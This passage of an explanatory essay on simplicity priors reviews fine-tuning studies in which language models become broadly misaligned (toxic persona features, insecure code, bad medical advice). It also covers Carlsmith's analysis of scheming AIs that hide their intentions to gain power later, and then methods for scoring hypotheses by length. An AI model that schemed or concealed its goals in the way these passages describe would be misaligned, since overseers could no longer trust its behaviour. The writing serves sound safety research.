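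A second explanation is that the model already has an internal feature for the trait, and training only has to strengthen it. Wang and colleagues searched 2.1 million features of GPT-4o's activations and found one that represents a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned models. However, the model probably has this feature because its training text contains so many toxic characters, so familiarity from text could still be the underlying cause.

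Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, separated the two explanations for factual knowledge. They assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe, and trained models on some of the city-animal pairs, such as Paris and crab, without mentioning continents. If a model then chose the crab for Munich, it must have used what it already knew about where the cities are.

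They did this with 70 kinds of fact in eleven models. New pairs generalised best when a simple probe could read the original fact (here, the continent) from the model's internal activity before training. Within each model, the correlation between how readable the fact was and how well the new pairs generalised was 0.87 to 0.92. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how often the subjects appear in text, how well the model recalled the facts, and the size of the dataset. So the way a model stores a fact matters even after accounting for how familiar its subject is. No one has tested whether the same holds for traits such as being unsafe.

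A third explanation is that the broad trait requires a smaller change to the weights. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B in two ways. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the eight open-ended questions.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
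|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.75% | 0.12% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.25% | 1.0% |

Drake and Eberstadt penalised large changes during full fine-tuning on the insecure code, which should have brought out the broad trait if it were simply the smaller change. The rate of misaligned answers never rose above 1.12 percent, even when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning to write insecure code. They propose that LoRA has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, so it reuses a malicious persona that the model already has. Full fine-tuning can build the separate mechanism. Bad medical advice is already closer to general misbehaviour, so training on it leads to broad misalignment under both methods.

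In description length, this is like the household cat from the discussion of the witch, because a model that already contains a malicious character only has to select it. Selecting one of a million stored characters would take about 20 bits.

Drake and Eberstadt's own results show that this explanation is incomplete. Removing the persona's direction from a model trained on bad medical advice reduced its rate of misaligned answers from about 21 to 10 percent. But when they pushed the model away from that direction during training, the rate rose from about 19 to 28 percent, apparently because training overcompensated.

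Harmful behavior also spreads more to questions that resemble the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the original model's internal activity on test questions with its activity on the training questions. The more similar the activity was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. Across 12 model-dataset combinations, the correlation between harmfulness and the distance between the two sets of activity averaged −0.73. Models that were only told in the prompt to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

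Li and colleagues also rewrote some of the training data in another format, for example by turning medical advice into computer code with the same content. On average, this roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. If the model had simply learned "be evil" from the content, changing the format should not have had such a large effect.

How far a behaviour spreads also depends on the context in which the model learns it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to show behaviours such as mentioning goblins, each under a fixed instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant", and then tested them under other instructions. Across 120 fine-tuned models, a behaviour usually spread further if the training instruction put the model in a state close to its default persona. The behaviour itself didn't change with the training instruction, so again the length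 of the rule doesn't explain how far it spread.

There may not even be a single broad trait to explain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 8 models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, found that fine-tuning on harmless preferences, such as unusual tastes in art, also produced misaligned answers, at rates of 4.5 to 5.9 percent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that differences in the length of the training answers largely explained the effect.

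These experiments fit the existing-feature explanation better than the idea that models follow whichever rule is shortest to say. Human text may still have given the models those features. It is also uncertain how far these fine-tuning results apply to in-context learning. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 models artificial languages by both methods. The two methods led to similar biases when the models had only partly learned a language, but the biases diverged as the models learned it better.

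### Which goal is simpler?

Good behaviour in training can also fit more than one goal. An AI might help users because it wants to help them, or because it wants to pass its tests and gain power later. People who study AI risk call the second kind a schemer. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the argument that training favours schemers because their goals can be simpler. A helpful AI needs one particular goal, which may be complicated. Many goals could motivate scheming, so training could settle on the simplest of them.

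The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger measures simplicity here by the length of the code one would need to rewrite the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. In his simplified analysis, as Carlsmith describes it, this length has three parts:

complexity of the AI = world model + method of planning + goal

The first two parts are the same for every AI he compares, so only the goal makes a difference. Carlsmith doubts this, because a schemer also has to work out when to hide its intentions, and that may take extra machinery.

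He also objects to the measure. Its results depend on the programming language, and he doesn't think we can assume the translation constant is too small to matter. He prefers to count the parameters a network uses for an algorithm, since a network has a limited number of them. An algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more for other tasks, which is a reason to expect training to favour it. That reason applies to short code only if short code also tends to use few parameters.

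It is unclear whether training favours short code for any other reason. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a result that under certain assumptions connects one measure of the size of a network's weights to the smallest circuit that does the same job. Nobody yet knows whether ordinary training minimises that measure.

Carlsmith's two example goals are pleasure and wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect, impermanent and incomplete things. Pleasure may be the simpler concept, but an AI that already understands both doesn't have to store either one again to pursue it. It only needs a pointer, something like "go for that". The table compares the two goals by several measures, using Carlsmith's invented figures for storage and addresses.

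| Measure | Simpler goal |
|---|---|
| Words in "seek pleasure" and "seek wabi-sabi" | neither, at 2 words each |
| Surprisal in ordinary English | pleasure |
| Parameters needed to store the concept | pleasure, at 23 against 10,000 |
| Pointer, if all pointers have the same length | neither |
| Pointer, if simpler concepts have shorter addresses (15 and 125,355) | pleasure, at 4 bits against 17 |
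| Pointer, if concepts used more in training have shorter addresses, after training on Japanese pottery | probably wabi-sabi |

The size of the difference is as uncertain as its direction. Carlsmith supposes that an AI has 2^50 concepts, about a million billion. Pointing to one of them takes at most 50 bits on average, so even if each bit takes a whole parameter, the simplest goal saves about 50 parameters out of a trillion, a negligible share of the network's capacity. Under the Solomonoff prior, however, 50 bits would make the simpler goal about a million billion times as probable. Whether the saving matters therefore depends on how strongly training favours simplicity.

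If models had a very strong preference for simplicity, an AI trained to collect gold coins might end up trying to maximise hydrogen, just because that happened to be the simplest long-term goal, even though hydrogen played no part in its training. Carlsmith doubts such predictions, and the fine-tuning experiments partly support him, because bad behaviour spread most readily to questions that resembled the training data. But those experiments measured answers to questions, which may generalise differently from long-term goals.

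## Can a model be made to count the complexity that words leave out?

The experiments so far looked for preferences that a language model already has. Another approach is to let the model propose hypotheses and score them with a separate formula. INABHYD's quality score is such a formula, but it relies on an answer key, and outside a benchmark nobody knows the simplest answer in advance. The methods below instead combine a measure of length with a measure of fit, much as a two-part code does. They differ in what they count as length, which affects whether a ghost counts as more complex than a clock.

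### Counting tokens

The cheapest method is to count the tokens in the hypothesis. Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, tried this on Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles in which a hidden rule changes one small grid of coloured cells into another. GPT-4 proposed several rules in English for each puzzle, and each rule received this score:

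score(h) = [1 − (L(h) − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)] × accuracy(h)

L(h) is the number of tokens in the hypothesis, L_min and L_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest hypotheses in the pool, and accuracy is the share of cells in the example grids that the hypothesis gets right. The hypotheses then vote on each cell of a new grid, weighted by score.

Barber and colleagues compared this with Bayesian model averaging, which gave every hypothesis the same prior and weighted it by its likelihood. They report three tests on grids of 25 cells:

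| Puzzle | Hypotheses | Token ranking | Model averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns alternately shift up and down | 6 | 64% of cells | 48% |
| Objects move to the centre | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Columns alternately shift up and down | 20 | 60% | 64% |

The two methods differed by four cells in the first test and one in the third, which is too few to establish which is better. Token ranking also gave more cautious predictions, but this may have little to do with length, because the two methods measured fit differently. A wrong cell usually lowers accuracy much less than it lowers a likelihood.

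The formula also differs from the Solomonoff prior, under which an extra bit always halves a program's weight. In the formula, the effect of an extra token depends on the other hypotheses in the pool. For example, hypotheses of 20, 30 and 40 tokens get simplicity scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, but if the model adds a useless hypothesis of 120 tokens, their scores become 1, 0.9 and 0.8.

Token ranking gives the longest hypothesis almost no weight, however accurate it is. In the test with 20 hypotheses, one was that objects stretch downward and overwrite each other. Model averaging gave it a weight of 0.080, among the highest, while token ranking gave it 0.008, the lowest.

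Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how the software splits text into tokens. A more basic problem is that "ghost" takes about as many tokens as "clock", so for hypotheses about minds this method makes the mistake Yudkowsky warned about.

### Using the model's own surprisal

A language model can also supply the length itself. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, uses a text's surprisal as its code length. To score a hypothesis h on data D with a model M and a prompt c, we can add two surprisals:

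L_M(h | c) + L_M(D | c, h)

The score adds the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis to the number needed to encode the data once the hypothesis is in the prompt. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) uses a sum of the same form for logical rules, but with a prior and likelihood designed for them.

Surprisal seems to carry some information about a hypothesis's quality. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) ranked scientific hypotheses by surprisal and by logits, the raw numbers a model converts into probabilities. It reports that this scoring worked better than prompting a model to judge the hypotheses. Raw logits aren't code lengths, though, because two hypotheses with equal probabilities can have different logits.

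Hu notes that surprisal is a valid code length only if the sender and receiver agree on the model, the tokens and the formatting. Surprisal is then an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant, for a machine that already contains the model. Hu warns that a contestant in a compression contest could cheat by hiding information in a model the others don't have. He proposes fixing the permitted software in advance and explicitly accounting for every model's parameters.

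### A short description of a very large judge

Leaving the model out of the count can be legitimate, as a recent result about model judges shows. These are language models that label the outputs of other models, for example as safe or unsafe. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, start with an existing judge, freeze its weights and train a small set of added numbers called an adaptor. Their prior for an adapted judge h is

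P(h) = 2^(−K(h | M)) / Z

M is the frozen model together with the instructions for decoding the adaptor, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The length of the compressed adaptor gives an upper limit on K(h | M). A shorter adaptor gives a stronger guarantee about the judge's error rate on new cases.

In one example, a judge with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers, and the adaptor stores one 2-bit number for each layer. These numbers take 64 bits, but the adaptor also stores a 16-bit scale for each layer, which brings the total to 576 bits. Lamb and colleagues reduced the total to 80 bits by using one scale for all the layers.

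Suppose neither version made a mistake on 792 examples, the size of the smallest dataset in the study. With 95 percent confidence, the formula would limit the error rate on new cases to about 8 percent for the 80-bit adaptor and 41 percent for the 576-bit one. If the description had to include all 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each, it would take 128 billion bits, and even the largest dataset, with about 300,000 examples, would give no useful guarantee.

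The guarantee is valid without counting those 128 billion bits because it only requires a prior fixed before anyone sees the examples. Any frozen model meets that condition, whatever it contains. The 80 bits therefore measure how far the judge has moved from its starting point, not how complicated the starting point was.

Surprisal has the same limit. If a model assigns a ghost hypothesis a surprisal of 24 bits, we can't tell from that number whether mentioning ghosts should take so few bits.

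### English for the prior, code for the likelihood

Kevin Ellis's method, from *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, uses words and programs for different jobs. A language model proposes concepts in English, another step translates each one into Python, and a computer runs the code to see what the concept predicts. The score is Bayes' rule:

P(C | X₁, …, X_K) ∝ P(C) × P(X₁ | C) × … × P(X_K | C)

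C is a concept stated in English and the Xs are the examples. In the number game, the code lists which numbers from 1 to 100 belong to the concept. Each example that belongs then has a likelihood of

P(X | C) = (1 − ε) / |C| + ε / 100

where |C| is the number of members and ε is a small chance that the example is just a random number. An example that doesn't belong gets only the second term.

Ellis tried two priors. The pretrained prior was the probability that a small language model gave to the English sentence. The tuned prior was calculated from 384 numbers that summarise the sentence, with the weight on each number learned from people's judgements. In the number game, the pretrained prior matched people's ratings fairly well and the tuned prior very closely, using 50 to 100 proposed concepts.

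Tuning mattered more for the "wudsy" rules about coloured shapes, where the tuned model explained 81 percent of the variation in people's responses. That was much better than GPT-4 alone and somewhat better than a system that searched about a billion logical formulas. Ellis suggests that tuning helped because people can phrase these rules in many ways and the pretrained prior was highly sensitive to syntax. "Small blue things" and "things that are blue and also small" state the same rule, but the second has a higher surprisal in most models.

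When Ellis replaced English with Python in the number game, the model fit people's ratings significantly worse, even with a tuned prior. This is some of the most direct evidence that people's preferences follow English more closely than code. But the Python version also proposed its concepts in Python, so it may have considered different concepts as well as weighing them differently. The ratings were also averages from only eight people.

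A later version makes the preference for short wording explicit. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, gave number concepts a prior proportional to e^(−words). For Zendo, a game about hidden rules for arrangements of shapes, they used 1/words². The first prior makes an eight-word rule about 55 times less probable than a four-word rule, while the second makes it only 4 times less probable. Preferring fewer words therefore doesn't define a prior without specifying how much each extra word lowers a rule's probability.

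Piriyakulkij and colleagues also tested 250 procedures for transforming lists of numbers. Their model used only five proposals at a time, but it was much better than a system that searched up to 500,000 programs at predicting which procedures people would find hard. They conclude that priors should work on something like language, while programs are better suited to comparing hypotheses with data.

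That conclusion is about modelling people. A prior that matches human judgements can also reproduce human mistakes. If people give agents too much weight, tuning a model on their answers would make it do the same.

### Making the hypothesis run

The strictest method accepts only executable programs and makes their length part of the score. Wong, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics*, describe LAPS, a system that builds programs from a library of reusable parts. It starts from two priors:

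P(program | library) = product of the probabilities of the parts it uses

P(library) ∝ exp(−λ × total size of the parts in the library)

Each extra part makes a program less probable. The second formula also counts the definitions, so naming a long program "Fnord" doesn't make it simple.

LAPS uses language to find good routines for its library. If it has solved several drawing tasks using polygons with sides 3 units long, compression alone might favour a routine that draws only polygons of that size. But descriptions such as "large six gon" and "small nine gon" repeat the word "gon", which suggests a more general polygon routine. With computer-generated descriptions, LAPS solved an average of 82 percent of new drawing tasks, compared with 43 percent for the same kind of system without language. Its best version solved 91 percent even when the new tasks came without descriptions, so the earlier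 descriptions had helped it build a better library.

Other systems learn their parts without any language. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, trained a network called NEO on pairs of observations from before and after a change. NEO explains each change as a sequence of learned steps, and chooses the number of steps k that minimises

λ^k × (error after k steps)

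In one test, NEO trained on only a third of the combinations of moves an object could make on a grid. When it inferred a program for an unfamiliar combination and applied that program to a new starting position, it was right 93 percent of the time, while networks that encoded the whole change as a single unit scored zero.

However, a strong preference for short programs made the network less accurate. When Baek and colleagues set λ to 1.2 in a version with room for 36 kinds of step, accuracy on unfamiliar combinations fell from 98 to 16 percent. The network had started to treat combinations of moves as single steps. This is the "Fnord" trick again, because the formula measures the number of steps in a program but not how much each step does.

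NEO found programs of about the right length with λ at 1.0 or 0.8. At 1.0 the formula has no length penalty, and at 0.8 it favours longer programs. The experiment therefore gives clearer support for building explanations from reusable steps than for penalising long explanations.

### One lamp, four scores

A toy example shows what each method can and can't correct. Someone watches a lamp for 60 minutes, and it is lit every third minute. A model proposes that a timer causes this, that a ghost causes it, or that a ghost causes it by following the same schedule as the timer. All the surprisals below are invented, and the scores rest on these assumptions:

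- Each word is one token, and the longest hypothesis in the pool has 20 words.
- A hypothesis that makes no prediction gets half the minutes right, and each minute then takes 1 bit to record.
- A program that simulates a ghost takes 1,000,000 bits, like the witch earlier.

In the first row, a higher score is better. The other rows give bits for the hypothesis plus bits for the data, so a lower total is better.

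| Method | "A timer lights the lamp every third minute" | "A ghost lights the lamp" | "A ghost lights the lamp every third minute" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count × accuracy | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Surprisal for both parts | 34 + 5 = 39 | 24 + 12 = 36 | 38 + 5 = 43 |
| English prior, code likelihood | 34 + 0 = 34 | 24 + 60 = 84 | 38 + 0 = 38 |
| Executable program | 48 + 0 = 48 | 1,000,000 + 60 = 1,000,060 | 1,000,048 + 0 = 1,000,048 |

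A better likelihood can solve the problem of the vague ghost explanation. The ghost gets more than half the timer's score under the token count, even though the timer explanation predicted every minute and the ghost predicted none. A proper likelihood would favour the timer by a factor of 2^60, about a billion billion.

The vague ghost hypothesis scores better when measured by surprisal. A language model would soon learn the pattern from the record itself, so the later minutes would take few bits whichever hypothesis was in the prompt. The ghost's score would then reflect predictions the model made without using the hypothesis. Running the hypothesis as code prevents this, because the code can't use anything the hypothesis left out.

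The timer and the ghost that keeps to a schedule predict the same 60 minutes, so no likelihood can separate them. Ellis's method could translate both into the Python rule `t%3==0`, which leaves out the ghost. Only the English prior still distinguishes them, by 4 bits in this example. A prompt about a haunted house could reverse that difference, and a prior that counts words would score the two equally.

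The executable program gives the timer a million-bit advantage only if the program has to simulate everything in the hypothesis. If it only has to reproduce the record, `t%3==0` is enough for both hypotheses. If the library already contains a `ghost()` function, calling it takes 7 characters, or 56 bits. A scorer who wants to count the ghost's complexity therefore has to require the simulation and also count the library's bits.

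### When nobody can write the program

Most everyday hypotheses are more like "she slammed the door because she was angry" than a rule about every third minute. Nobody can write a Python program that predicts what an angry neighbour would do, so the strictest method can't score this hypothesis. The other methods still work, but they have drawbacks.

Counting tokens is still easy, but someone has to decide what the hypothesis predicts before measuring its accuracy. Surprisal can be measured without that decision, but it favors familiar stories and counts the model's own guesses in favor of vague ones.

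In Ellis's method, a language model's judgement can replace the code. Piriyakulkij and colleagues did this for a shopping assistant that asks customers questions to find out which product they want. A Python program generally can't check whether a shampoo fits a customer's answer, so they asked a language model how well the two matched. Their assistant chose more informative questions than ordinary prompting did. But the same kind of model now supplies both the hypotheses and the likelihood. If it overestimates how plausible angry neighbours are, it may both propose them too readily and overstate how well they explain the noise.

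A program could also call a language model whenever it has to predict what an angry person would do. The program would be short and executable, but its length would again leave out everything inside the model. This omission is reasonable for the neighbour, because we already know that people exist and get angry, but less so for a ghost.

Records of past causes can sometimes replace length as the source of the prior. Suppose people have traced the odd behavior of 1,000 lamps to its causes and found no ghosts. The rule (k + 1)/(n + 2), used earlier to predict digits, would put the probability that a ghost is behind the next case at 1 in 1,002, a penalty of about 10 bits. This is far less than the million bits that a simulation would need, but it comes from experience with lamps and doesn't require anyone to measure the complexity of a mind.
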